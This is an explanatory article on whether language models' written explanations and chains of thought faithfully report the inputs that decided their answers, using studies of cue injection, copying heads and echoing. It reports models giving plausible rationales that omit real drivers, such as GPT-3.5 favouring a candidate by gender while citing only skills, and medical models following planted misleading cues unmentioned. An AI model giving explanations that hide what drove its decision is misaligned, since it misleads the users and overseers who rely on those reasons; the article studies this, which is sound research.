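# Do language models' written explanations reveal the inputs that decided their answers?

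## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models, which power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to screen job applications and grade written work, and they often ask for a reason along with the decision. The model produces one, usually in fluent and sensible prose, which researchers call a free-text explanation or rationale.

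An explanation can sound right without naming what actually produced the decision, and the difference sometimes matters legally. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice listing the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that both the regulation and the purpose of the law behind it require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision.

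### Before the answer or after it

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, given all the text so far, then draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. It therefore matters a good deal whether the answer or the explanation comes first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two orders as formulas. Write *x* for the input, *a* for the answer and *e* for the explanation, and read "~" as "comes from a draw on". When the answer comes first:

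*a* ~ P(*a* | *x*), then *e* ~ P(*e* | *x*, *a*)

This is a post-hoc explanation. The model writes it after the answer, so the explanation cannot have affected the answer. The second formula also conditions on the answer. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to one option and 40% to another, and the second is sampled. The explanation will usually support the sampled option, and the text will not show how close the probabilities were. The formula allows for rationalisation, meaning an explanation that supports an answer reached on other grounds.

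A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. With *r* for the reasoning, the order becomes:

*r* ~ P(*r* | *x*), then *a* ~ P(*a* | *x*, *r*)

The reasoning can now affect the answer, because the model generates the answer from text that includes the reasoning, but it doesn't have to. The input *x* is still in the second formula, and any part of it can affect the answer without passing through *r*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a pattern from mathematics problems in which a model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, to add up the perimeter, without writing any correction. Following the written steps would give a different total, so the model must have used some computation that the steps leave out.

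Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that a post-hoc explanation can draw on anything better than a guess, because it comes from the same process as the answer, with no access to information about that process. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, argue that because the same network produces both, the explaining step can in principle access or simulate the deciding step. These positions are closer than they look, because a model that is able to describe its own decision might still not do so, and only a test can show whether it does.

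### Convincing and accurate

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for what such a test should measure. It distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's decision. An explanation of which inputs mattered is faithful to the degree that it names the parts of the input that affected the answer and no others.

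Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here.

They also warn against treating an explanation's usefulness as evidence of its faithfulness. A system could explain its answers by highlighting words in the question, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and do better at their task as a result, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the system's decisions.

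Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the process it describes leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where the explanation doesn't match the process. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". It makes more sense to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

### Leaving out and making up

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. The same explanation can be both.

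A small experiment in *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of unfaithful explanations. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man who was highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it again preferred the woman, now candidate A, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in more than 80% of cases and age in well over half, but never cited gender.

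So the explanations were incomplete, and they may also have been unsound. A woman with A's profile won 70% of the time and a woman with B's profile won 74%, so the ages, traits and skills together made a net difference of about four points, too small to distinguish from chance in 100 trials. This could mean that those details didn't affect the choice. But A's experience may have favored A while B's skills favored B, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Testing this would require changing the ages and nothing else.

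*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) treats explanations as compressed versions of the underlying reasoning and argues that they should not be expected to list every influence. On that view, a missing cue may show incompleteness rather than "true unfaithfulness". The point about compression is fair, and even Barez and colleagues, who include completeness among their requirements, do not ask for a one-to-one match with the model's internal computation. But a summary should leave out the smallest influences first, and the explanation in the nurse example left out the largest influence anyone had measured. If faithfulness comes in degrees, an omission reduces it in proportion to the size of the missing influence.

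### What counts as a driver

Judging whether an explanation is faithful requires a way to establish what influenced the answer. Matton and colleagues use intervention, which means they change one thing in the input, hold the rest fixed and compare the answers. A driver is a part of the input that changes the probability of the answer when it is removed or altered. A comparison between two inputs that differ in one respect is a counterfactual test.

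Here is an invented case with round numbers. A company asks a model to choose between two suppliers, Arden and Birch, on the strength of a short brief. Someone runs the same brief 200 times, and the model picks Arden 100 times. Then they plant a remark in the brief praising Arden's "proven reliability", change nothing else and run it another 200 times. Now the model picks Arden 140 times. The remark is a cue, meaning a piece of context that pushes towards one option, and Arden is the option it favours. Its effect is the difference between the two rates:

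P(Arden | with remark) − P(Arden | without remark) = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

The effect is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 29 points. Because the interval excludes zero, chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect, so the remark is a driver of the answers.

The size of an effect depends on the comparison. Replacing the remark with the same praise for Birch would probably have a larger effect than deleting it. Formal scores of faithfulness depend on such choices, and Shanklin and colleagues show that two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

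### Why one run cannot settle it

In any one of the 140 runs where the model read the remark and picked Arden, we can't tell whether it would have picked Arden anyway, because nobody observed that run without the remark. We have only two totals, from separate runs, and the remark could have affected individual runs in very different ways and still produced them. To see this, we can pair each of the 200 runs that included the remark with an imagined run that is identical except that the remark is missing. There are four kinds of pair, depending on whether the model picks Arden in each run. The last two columns of the table show two ways to divide the pairs among these kinds, both giving exactly 140 Arden picks with the remark and 100 without it.

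| Choice with the remark | Choice without it | Fewest Arden choices that needed the remark | Most Arden choices that needed the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | Arden | 100 | 40 |
| Arden | Birch | 40 | 100 |
| Birch | Arden | 0 | 60 |
| Birch | Birch | 60 | 0 |

In one story, the remark switched 40 runs to Arden and changed no others. In the other, it switched 100 runs to Arden and 60 away. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved general limits for problems of this form. Here, those limits put the probability that a given choice of Arden depended on the remark between 29% (0.20/0.70) and 71% (0.50/0.70). The lower figure is exact only if the remark never turns the model away from Arden. That may not hold, because a model might well mark a supplier down for praise that reads like advertising.

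Tian and Pearl note that courts have often looked for a doubling of risk before holding a cause responsible for an individual case, because a doubling guarantees that the cause was probably necessary. The remark multiplies Arden's chances by only 1.4, which is too small an increase to establish even that the remark was probably necessary.

Rerunning the model with the same random numbers does not solve this problem. It shows only what one sampling program would have done, and another program using the same probabilities can match the random numbers to words differently.

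This is why the definition of a driver refers to probability. The remark raised the probability that the model would choose Arden from 50% to 70% on every run of that brief, so an explanation of an Arden choice that leaves out the remark is incomplete, even on runs where the model would have chosen Arden without it.

### Why the text cannot settle it either

Suppose the explanation on one of those runs reads, "Arden has the stronger delivery record," and a second model, given the same brief, writes the same sentence but picks Arden 70% of the time whether or not the remark is there. The sentence omits the remark's influence on the first model's choice, but it may be a complete explanation of the second's. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the sentence alone, because the difference lies in how the models behave on an input the reader has not seen. An explanation that credited the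 remark would be right about the first model and wrong about the second.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Evidence that an explanation is faithful has to come from further runs of the model. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, Llama 2 rejected a candidate for a software job. Asked for a minimal edit to the résumé that would change its answer, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers then gave the edited résumé to the model in a new session, and it answered yes. They used a new session because in the old one the model might have said yes only because it had been asked for an edit that would lead to that answer. One rerun is still weak evidence, because both answers and explanations vary from run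 to run on identical input, as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress.

### The human precedent

Psychologists have found the same problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers (Tide, for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

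In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked the reason for a choice, they judge what would plausibly cause such a choice rather than remember how they decided. In support, they reported that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment named much the same influences as its participants.

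Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students a cue had influenced by subtracting the count without the cue from the count with it, the same subtraction that gives 40 for the suppliers. They also conceded that the cue may have been only one of several causes. In that case, an explanation such as "My mother uses Tide" could be true but incomplete.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision, not awareness of making it. That objection may defend introspection, but it does little to defend a model's explanation, because readers want to learn the causes from it.

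*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that, in some settings, people can report fairly accurately what influenced their choices. Participants made 100 choices between homes or between films, each option described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those that best fitted the choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices. A language model's explanation would have to pass a similar comparison with observers before we could conclude that it was more than a well-informed guess.

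## How wording from the context gets into the explanation

Suppose the model that read the remark about Arden picks Arden and writes, "Arden has proven reliability." The sentence matches the remark's wording without mentioning the remark. This reuse is an echo if the phrase appears more often with the remark than without it. An acknowledgement would be a sentence such as "The remark about Arden's reliability influenced my choice." A model can echo a remark without acknowledging its influence, because repeating earlier text is one of the simplest operations it performs internally.

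### How a model copies a phrase

Language models represent each token in a text as a long list of numbers, which they update layer by layer. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token's position to another's. When the model is about to predict the next token, each head gives every earlier position a weight and adds up what it reads there. *The Intrusion Pathway*, by Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), writes the head's output, in simplified form, as:

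*o* = Σ *αₚ* *W* *xₚ*

Here *xₚ* is the list of numbers at position *p*, *αₚ* is the weight the head gives that position, and *W* is a fixed matrix, learned in training, that turns what the head reads into an adjustment to the prediction.

Some heads, called induction heads, use this to continue a pattern that has occurred before. Say the remark reads "Arden offers proven reliability" and the model has so far written "Arden has proven". Treating each word as one token, the copying goes like this:

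1. As the model processes the remark, a head in an early layer marks the position of "reliability" with the information that "proven" came just before it.
2. Once the model has written "proven" in its explanation, an induction head in a later layer gives a large weight to positions that carry this mark, and so to "reliability".
3. The head's output raises the score of "reliability" as the next token.

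These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by *e*², or about 7.4. If "reliability" had a 5% chance of coming next, this would raise it to 28%.

The process works even when the phrase is nonsense. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Category 40 ids node struction". When the first four items appear again, the model predicts "struction".

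### Copying without a matching word

Induction explains how "reliability" follows "proven", but the model has to write "proven" first. Niu and colleagues describe a broader tendency, contextual entrainment, that could help explain this first step. Any token that has appeared in the context becomes more probable later, whether or not the words before it match.

Researchers gave five models short factual prompts, such as one asking which continent Greece is in, and sometimes put another sentence or a single random word in front. Before they were added, these words typically had between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming next. Adding them to the context could make them 10 to 100 times more likely, and even random words like "Promotion" became more likely. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

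A word whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1% is still unlikely at any one point, but an explanation has many points where it could appear. If the probability stayed at 1% for 50 tokens, the word would appear in about 40% of explanations, compared with 0.5% if it stayed at 0.01%. Real probabilities vary from token to token, so this only illustrates how small increases add up.

Kukreja and colleagues call copying without a matching cue "parroting". When they removed the earlier matching token but left the copied word in place, copying weakened but did not disappear. The same attention heads can copy with or without a matching cue, and some make several words from the context more likely at once. They can also favour words associated with the copied ones, so a remark about reliability might make "dependable" more likely too.

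Whole sentences get the same boost. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models with factual sentences and with statements of opinion. For a context sentence *c* of *n* tokens and a question *q*, they measured:

*E* = (1/*n*) Σ [log P(*cᵢ* | *c*, *q*, *c*₍<ᵢ₎) − log P(*cᵢ* | *q*, *c*₍<ᵢ₎)]

*E* is the average change in the log-probability of each token of a sentence, given the tokens before it, when the sentence has already appeared in the prompt. With supporting opinion statements, *E* was 3.91 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.35 for the largest, which means the typical token became about 50 times more probable in the small model and 29 times in the large one.

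Larger models gave a bigger boost to sentences that were similar but not identical to the one in the prompt. Liu and Chu think larger models pick up more of a context's topic and style and rely less on its exact tokens. If so, larger models will more often echo a context by paraphrasing it, which is harder to detect than copying.

The heads behind these effects seem to work across subjects. In Liu and Chu's experiments, switching off 2% to 4% of heads roughly halved the boost, while switching off the same number of random heads barely changed it. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested 19 kinds of relation between words, using prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where "Tokyo" competes with the right answer. The 80 heads they chose on a mixture of these relations countered the distraction about as well as heads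 chosen separately for each.

### When a model repeats its prompt

Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied an extreme case, in which a model responds to a prompt by repeating it. They tested six small models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and OLMo families, all instruction-tuned (further trained to follow requests). They counted a response as a full echo if it began with the entire prompt, and as a partial echo if it began with at least 40% of the prompt's tokens.

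The researchers deliberately collected prompts likely to cause echoing. Half of the 768 prompts had triggered copying in a screening test. The researchers produced the other half by feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts, repeating this ten times.

They also varied the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Most models echoed more at low temperatures, so chance alone doesn't explain the echoes. On the fed-back prompts, SmolLM2's echo rate rose from 2.3% at a temperature of 1 to 10.2% at 0.3 and 12.5% at 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. Gemma's rate stayed near 9% throughout, and Qwen's never rose much above 0.5%.

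Okulska and colleagues tested what happens once an echo has begun. They took 128 prompts that had not caused echoes in screening, forced each answer to start with the prompt's first few tokens, and let the model continue freely. In a separate experiment, they used the echo-prone prompts and switched off the attention heads that looked most like induction heads, judging by how strongly each head matched earlier patterns in repeated random text. The table shows full and partial echoes combined, as a percentage of responses at temperature 1.

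| Model | First 2 tokens forced | First 5 tokens forced | Echo-prone prompts, all heads on | 8 likely induction heads off | 16 likely induction heads off | 16 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 16.1 | 39.9 | 4.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.65 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.7 | 39.8 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11.7 | 26.1 | 1.97 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 20.2 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
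| OLMo-2 13B | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 1.7 | 7.7 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

Qwen almost never started an echo on its own, but when given the first five tokens of one, it continued as often as Gemma did. Starting and continuing an echo therefore seem to be separate problems. The likely induction heads matter a great deal, at least for continuing. Memorised text may help start an echo. Among prompts tested on OLMo, 33% of those that caused echoes opened with five words that also occurred together in its public training data, compared with 9% of the others. For SmolLM2 the gap was smaller, at 26% against 18%.

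This study examined repeated prompts rather than explanations. Its definition excludes responses that paraphrase the prompt or quote it partway through, which is how an echo in an explanation would usually look, so we can't use its rates to estimate how often explanations echo a cue. The forcing experiment does make it plausible that an explanation which has begun a phrase from the cue will finish it.

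### Priming of words, meanings and sentence structure

People who have just read or heard a word or sentence are more likely to produce a similar one, an effect psychologists call priming. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) looked for this effect in text written by seven base models, which are trained to predict text but have had no instruction tuning.

One study tested language models on the two English ways of describing a transfer, "gave the man the book" and "gave the book to the man". Each model read a sentence with one of these structures, then completed an unrelated opening such as "The student sent the". The models produced a structure more often after reading an example of it than after reading the other structure, a sentence with neither, or no sentence at all.

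The effect was generally stronger when the new sentence was about a person from the earlier one. Completions that repeated the structure also tended to be closer to the earlier sentence in wording and meaning, though Pucci and colleagues don't claim that one kind of repetition caused the other. A remark that "Arden stands out for its proven reliability" might therefore lead to an explanation that "Arden stands out for its low prices", which repeats the remark's structure but not its claim about reliability.

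### Base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning changes how models respond to repetition. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, had seven base models and eight instruction-tuned ones fill in blanks in sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___". The target word, here "rash", had already filled the blank in other sentences. After three earlier appearances, it was 8 to 62 times more probable in the base models but only about 2 to 6 times in the tuned ones. The number of sentences in between made no detectable difference in the base models, but the effect faded with distance in the tuned ones.

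In another task, the models repeatedly sorted the same nouns into living and nonliving things. Seeing a word again made every base model favour the right answer more strongly, but two of the tuned models favoured it less. Much of the base models' gain came from the answers they had already given. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, only about 15% of the gain remained.

Switching off ten heads cut the gain in the base version of Llama 3 from 6.89 to 2.62 (in log-probability), but only from 2.05 to 1.97 in the tuned version. In the table above, echoes nearly disappeared even though all the models were instruction-tuned. These results seem to conflict, but the experiments measured different things, and repeating a long passage relies on pattern matching far more than preferring one label does. Ren and Wang also chose their heads by how well attention to earlier appearances predicted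 the gain. This relationship was very weak in tuned models, so they may have missed the heads that mattered.

Liu and Chu found that tuning hardly changed the boost that models give to a sentence from the context. In three pairs of models, the average rise in log-probability was 2.42, 2.11 and 1.67 before tuning and 2.32, 2.14 and 1.48 after. But the context damaged the answers less after tuning. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence cut the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 79% to 45%, and that of the tuned version only from 79% to 73%. Tuning may leave most of the pull towards repetition in place but keep it from deciding a factual answer. That protection could be weaker in an explanation, where borrowed wording doesn't have to compete with a single right answer.

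Whether instruction-tuned or base models echo more depends on how echoing is measured. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) compared the grammar rules used in replies from 16 models with those used in the human messages just before them. An example of such a rule is "a noun phrase consists of an article and a noun". The odds that a rule from the message would reappear in the reply were 1.56 times as high for instruction-tuned models as for base models.

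But tuned models' replies also shared more rules with messages from unrelated conversations. The replies contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match any message. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the odds for tuned models fell to 0.60 times those for base models.

### Measuring an echo

Measures of shared wording have the same weakness, because two texts about the same decision will share words even if neither influenced the other. One approach is to count the n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that appear in both texts. For single words, a common score is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined.

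For example, a model might read the remark "Arden offers proven reliability" and write the explanation "Arden has proven reliability and lower costs". The two share three of their eight distinct words, a score of 0.375. Without the remark, the model might have written "Arden has strong reliability and lower costs", which shares two of nine distinct words with the remark, a score of 0.22. Only the difference of about 0.15 could come from the model copying the remark. A real test would average over many runs with and without the remark.

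Exact word matching, which some faithfulness scores also use, misses other forms of the same word. Researchers can instead match word stems, so that "reliab" covers both "reliable" and "reliability". They then take the share of explanations that contain the stem when the cue is in the context and subtract the share that contain it when the cue is absent.

Comparing stems still misses "dependable". Embedding similarity can catch it. Another model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Texts with similar meanings score close to 1, but unrelated texts don't necessarily score 0. In Pucci and colleagues' experiment, Phi-2's completions had an average similarity of 0.26 to an unrelated earlier sentence even when they did not repeat its structure. Completions that did repeat the structure averaged 0.36,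 which would be hard to interpret without the 0.26 for comparison.

Runs without the cue are the most direct baseline, but adding a cue also makes the prompt longer and draws attention to a subject. An unrelated text of similar length controls for the length. Controlling for the subject requires a comparison text that discusses the same subject in different words.

A cue can also raise the count by changing the choice. Suppose "reliab" appears in 50% of explanations for choosing Arden and 10% of those for choosing Birch, whether or not the model has read the remark. If the model chooses Arden 100 times out of 200, the stem appears in 30% of explanations. If the remark raises that to 140 times, the stem appears in 38%, an increase of eight points even though the model copied nothing from the remark. Comparing only the explanations for Arden would remove the difference in this example, though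 echo and choice can be connected in other ways too.

### The "lexical echo" in GPT-5

Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, measured echoes in the justifications that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote for its interpretations of a footnote in a 1975 sociology paper. The footnote credits one author with introducing a distinction between "references" and "citations", and says that two others then "reiterated" it. GPT-5 had to suggest five purposes the footnote might serve beyond giving credit, and justify each.

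Simons varied the prompt in two ways. One version asked for the five interpretations straight away, and the other first took the model through three steps of analysis. Each version included either no examples of hidden motives for citing or one of two short paragraphs of examples. The "Toward" paragraph gave motives that Simons thought might fit this footnote. It said, for example, that "a paper can rewrite an idea's genealogy" and that authors may "enroll rival audiences". The "Away" paragraph gave motives that seemed to fit the footnote poorly, such as pointing students to introductory material. Simons ran each of the six combinations 15 times with GPT-5, which produced 450 interpretations, 150 each for "Toward", "Away" and no examples.

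Simons drew up a list of 78 word stems and other vocabulary items from the two paragraphs and recorded whether each appeared in each interpretation. The effect of the Toward paragraph on a stem is the average of two differences, one for each version of the prompt:

effect = ½ [(*p*₁,Toward − *p*₁,none) + (*p*₄,Toward − *p*₄,none)]

Here *p* is the share of interpretations containing the stem, and the subscripts 1 and 4 stand for the one-step and four-step prompts. The runs with no paragraph are the baseline, because a word like "citation" would appear in interpretations of this footnote even without the paragraph.

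The analysis did not treat the five interpretations from the same run as independent. It also corrected for the number of comparisons, because with 78 items and the usual 5% threshold, about four would look significant by chance even if the paragraph had no effect.

Seven stems from the Toward paragraph passed this test:

| Stem | Rise in percentage points | Extra interpretations out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
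| enrol | 18.0 | 27 |
| genealog | 13.3 | 20 |
| slippag | 12.0 | 18 |
| refram | 9.3 | 14 |
| audience | 9.3 | 14 |
| rival | 5.3 | 8 |
| rewrit | 4.7 | 7 |

No stem found only in the Away paragraph showed a significant increase after the correction, although "social" and "reader" each rose by 6.7 points. The paragraph did affect the ideas, since all eight interpretations that said the footnote was there to teach readers came from runs with the Away paragraph. A cue can evidently supply a reason without reliably increasing the use of its words.

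The stem "audience" also rose by 8.0 points with the Away paragraph, which doesn't contain it. That rise wasn't significant after the correction either, but it is nearly as large as the 9.3-point rise with the Toward paragraph. Some of the Toward effect on this word may therefore have come from a focus on readers in general, not from copying. Comparing the Toward runs only with the no-paragraph runs would have hidden this possibility.

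The four-step prompt lowered the use of "reference" by 35.6 points and "citation" by 32.4, but it also shortened the average interpretation from 607 characters to 388. Shorter texts are less likely to contain any given word, so the drop may not reflect weaker copying. This is less of a concern for the Toward results, because length differed little between the paragraph conditions.

Simons cautions that the increases don't prove direct copying, since the paragraph could have suggested ideas that GPT-5 then expressed in the words that naturally go with them. This did happen to some extent, as interpretations about bringing different audiences together, the idea that goes with "enrol", increased from 18 to 27 under Toward. But those nine extra interpretations could account for only a third of the 27 extra uses of "enrol", so the paragraph probably changed GPT-5's choice of words as well as its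 ideas.

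## Why echoing goes with choosing the favoured option

GPT-5 had no options to choose between in Simons's experiment, so those results can't show whether a model that repeats a cue also tends to pick the option the cue supports. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) provide data on this in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They tested three reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before their visible response, on multiple-choice medical questions with one added sentence that favoured a wrong option. On some runs the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim, such as a false statement about how bile drains from part of the liver. On others it was a bare suggestion like "The correct answer is D."

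Both kinds of cue led the models to choose the favoured wrong option more often. Without a cue, they chose it on 5% to 12% of the 8,627 questions. The fabricated claim raised this to 21% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 43% for its open model gpt-oss-120b and 63% for R1-14B, a much smaller model from DeepSeek. The suggestion raised it to 49%, 62% and 73%, respectively.

For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad had another model check whether each visible response mentioned the cue. Stating or paraphrasing a fabricated claim counted as a mention, which is a looser standard than an echo because the wording could differ. A suggestion counted as mentioned only if the response referred to the suggestion itself, as in "we are told the answer is D". Linzmayer and Elhadad report how often responses that didn't mention the cue chose the favoured option, and their other counts allow rough estimates for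 responses that did mention it. The table gives the percentage for each group.

| Model | Fabricated claim, mentioned | Fabricated claim, not mentioned | Suggestion, mentioned | Suggestion, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 79 | 9 | 67 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85 | 15 | about 100 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 2 | 81 | 61 |

When the cue was fabricated evidence, mentioning its claim was strongly associated with choosing the favoured option in all three models. Responses that left the claim out chose that option about as rarely as responses to questions with no cue. Mentioning a claim can also mean rejecting it, since more than half of the GPT-5.4 responses that mentioned one chose another option.

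The association is weaker when the cue is a bare suggestion, and in R1-14B it is reversed. "The correct answer is D" gives no reason that a model could use to argue for D, and 73% to 93% of responses never referred to the suggestion. Models could adopt the suggested answer and defend it entirely with facts from the case. Echoing seems to go with choosing the favoured option mainly when the cue contains wording that helps justify that option.

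### Four routes to the same association

Go back to the remark praising Arden's "proven reliability". Choosing Arden and repeating that phrase could go together for at least four reasons.

The remark might affect the choice and the wording separately. Its praise makes the model more likely to choose Arden, and the copying heads described earlier make the model more likely to repeat the remark's words, whichever supplier it chooses. Echoes will then be more common among the Arden choices when runs with and without the remark are pooled, even though neither the choice nor the wording affects the other.

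Alternatively, the model may choose its answer first and then write an explanation using whatever supports it. After answering "Arden", it has to continue with something good about Arden, and the remark is the easiest praise in the brief to repeat. After answering "Birch", it has little use for the remark. In that case the model echoes the remark because it chose Arden, and the remark may not have influenced the choice at all.

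If the model reasons before it answers, echoing a phrase can influence its choice. For example, it may write "Arden has proven reliability" because the phrase is easy to copy, and having that sentence in the text then makes Arden the more likely answer.

The remark may also be real evidence. For example, it might come from a customer who has used both suppliers. If the model gives it reasonable weight and writes, "A past customer reports that Arden has proven reliability," the explanation is faithful, but a count of repeated words would treat this echo the same as the others.

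If every run uses the same brief and the model answers before explaining, the remark's separate effects on choice and wording can't produce the association. The runs are identical until the model draws its answer. In the notation used earlier, it then draws the explanation from P(*e* | *x*, *a*). Because *x* is constant, only *a* can vary, so a higher echo rate after "Arden" than after "Birch" must be due to the answer.

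Most evaluations pool many prompts, as the medical study did. A remark might be both persuasive and easy to quote in one prompt and neither in another. Choosing the favoured option and echoing the remark would then be correlated across prompts, even if neither affected the other. The argument also fails when the model reasons before answering, because the reasoning differs from run to run.

### What the supplier runs can show

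Suppose the phrase "proven reliability" never appears in explanations unless the remark is in the brief, so that every use of it is an echo. The 200 runs with the remark divide like this:

| Choice | Echo | No echo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 84 | 56 | 140 |
| Birch | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The model chose Arden in 84 of the 90 runs with an echo (93%) and in 56 of the 110 runs without one (51%). This difference does not by itself establish that the remark decided most of those 84 choices.

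The runs without the remark tell against this. As we saw earlier, they imply that only 40 of the 140 Arden choices needed the remark, provided it never turned a choice away from Arden. Even if all 40 of those contain an echo, that leaves

84 − 40 = 44

echoing choices that the model would have made without it. The number could be as high as 84, since all 40 of the choices that needed the remark might be among the 56 with no echo.

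The assumption that praise never backfires matters here, and it can be false. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models from five families which of two groups of people they would prefer to save from death. They ran each choice with no cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the matching cue favouring the other. A cue moved choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about one point when they reran the same prompts. But nearly 18% of the statistically significant shifts went against the cue. When the user expressed a preference for saving old people, GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose the young 74% of the time, up from 58% with no cue.

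If praise for Arden sometimes backfired in this way, as many as 100 Arden choices could have depended on the remark, enough to cover all 84 echoing choices. So without the assumption, anywhere from none to all of the 84 could have depended on it.

The association would also survive if the remark had no effect on the choice at all. Keep the echo rates as they are, 60% in explanations for Arden and 10% in those for Birch, but let the model choose each supplier 100 times:

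| Choice | Echo | No echo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Birch | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Arden still wins 60 of the 70 echoing runs, or 86%, and only 31% of the others. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of an Arden choice with and without an echo, is exactly the same in the two tables:

(84 × 54) / (56 × 6) = (60 × 90) / (40 × 10) = 13.5

The association between echoing the remark and choosing Arden depends only on how often the phrase appears in explanations for each supplier. A strong association therefore shows only that praise for Arden is more useful in defending Arden than in defending Birch, which we would expect whether or not the remark changed the choice. To find out whether it did, we still need the runs without the remark.

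### Tests that separate the routes

Asking for the answer before the explanation tests whether the echoed words influence the answer. If the remark still raises Arden from 50% to 70%, the effect doesn't require the echo. If the effect shrinks, some of it may have depended on the written reasoning. That wouldn't prove that the echo was responsible, because answering first also removes the rest of the reasoning.

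Another test is for the experimenter to write "Arden" or "Birch" as the model's answer and ask the model to continue with an explanation. If "proven reliability" is as common in explanations for Birch as in those for Arden, the copying doesn't depend on the choice. If it appears in 60% of explanations after a forced "Arden" and 10% after a forced "Birch", the model is copying words that suit the answer.

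To test the words alone, the experimenter can use them in the brief without supporting either supplier, for example by writing that the buyer's own vans have "proven reliability". If echoes rise but the model still chooses Arden 50% of the time, that would mean the words are easily copied but don't influence the choice unless they praise a supplier.

Blandfort and colleagues ran a related test but measured only choices, not echoes. Their cues included a sentence about a survey in which people preferred to save one group. The control sentence mentioned a survey showing that the same group listens to more jazz. For DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, relevant cues had more than twice the average effect of irrelevant ones. But for Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, the jazz survey shifted the log-odds by 2.94 on average, compared with 1.63 for the survey about saving people, so naming a group in a familiar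 kind of sentence was enough to shift its choices.

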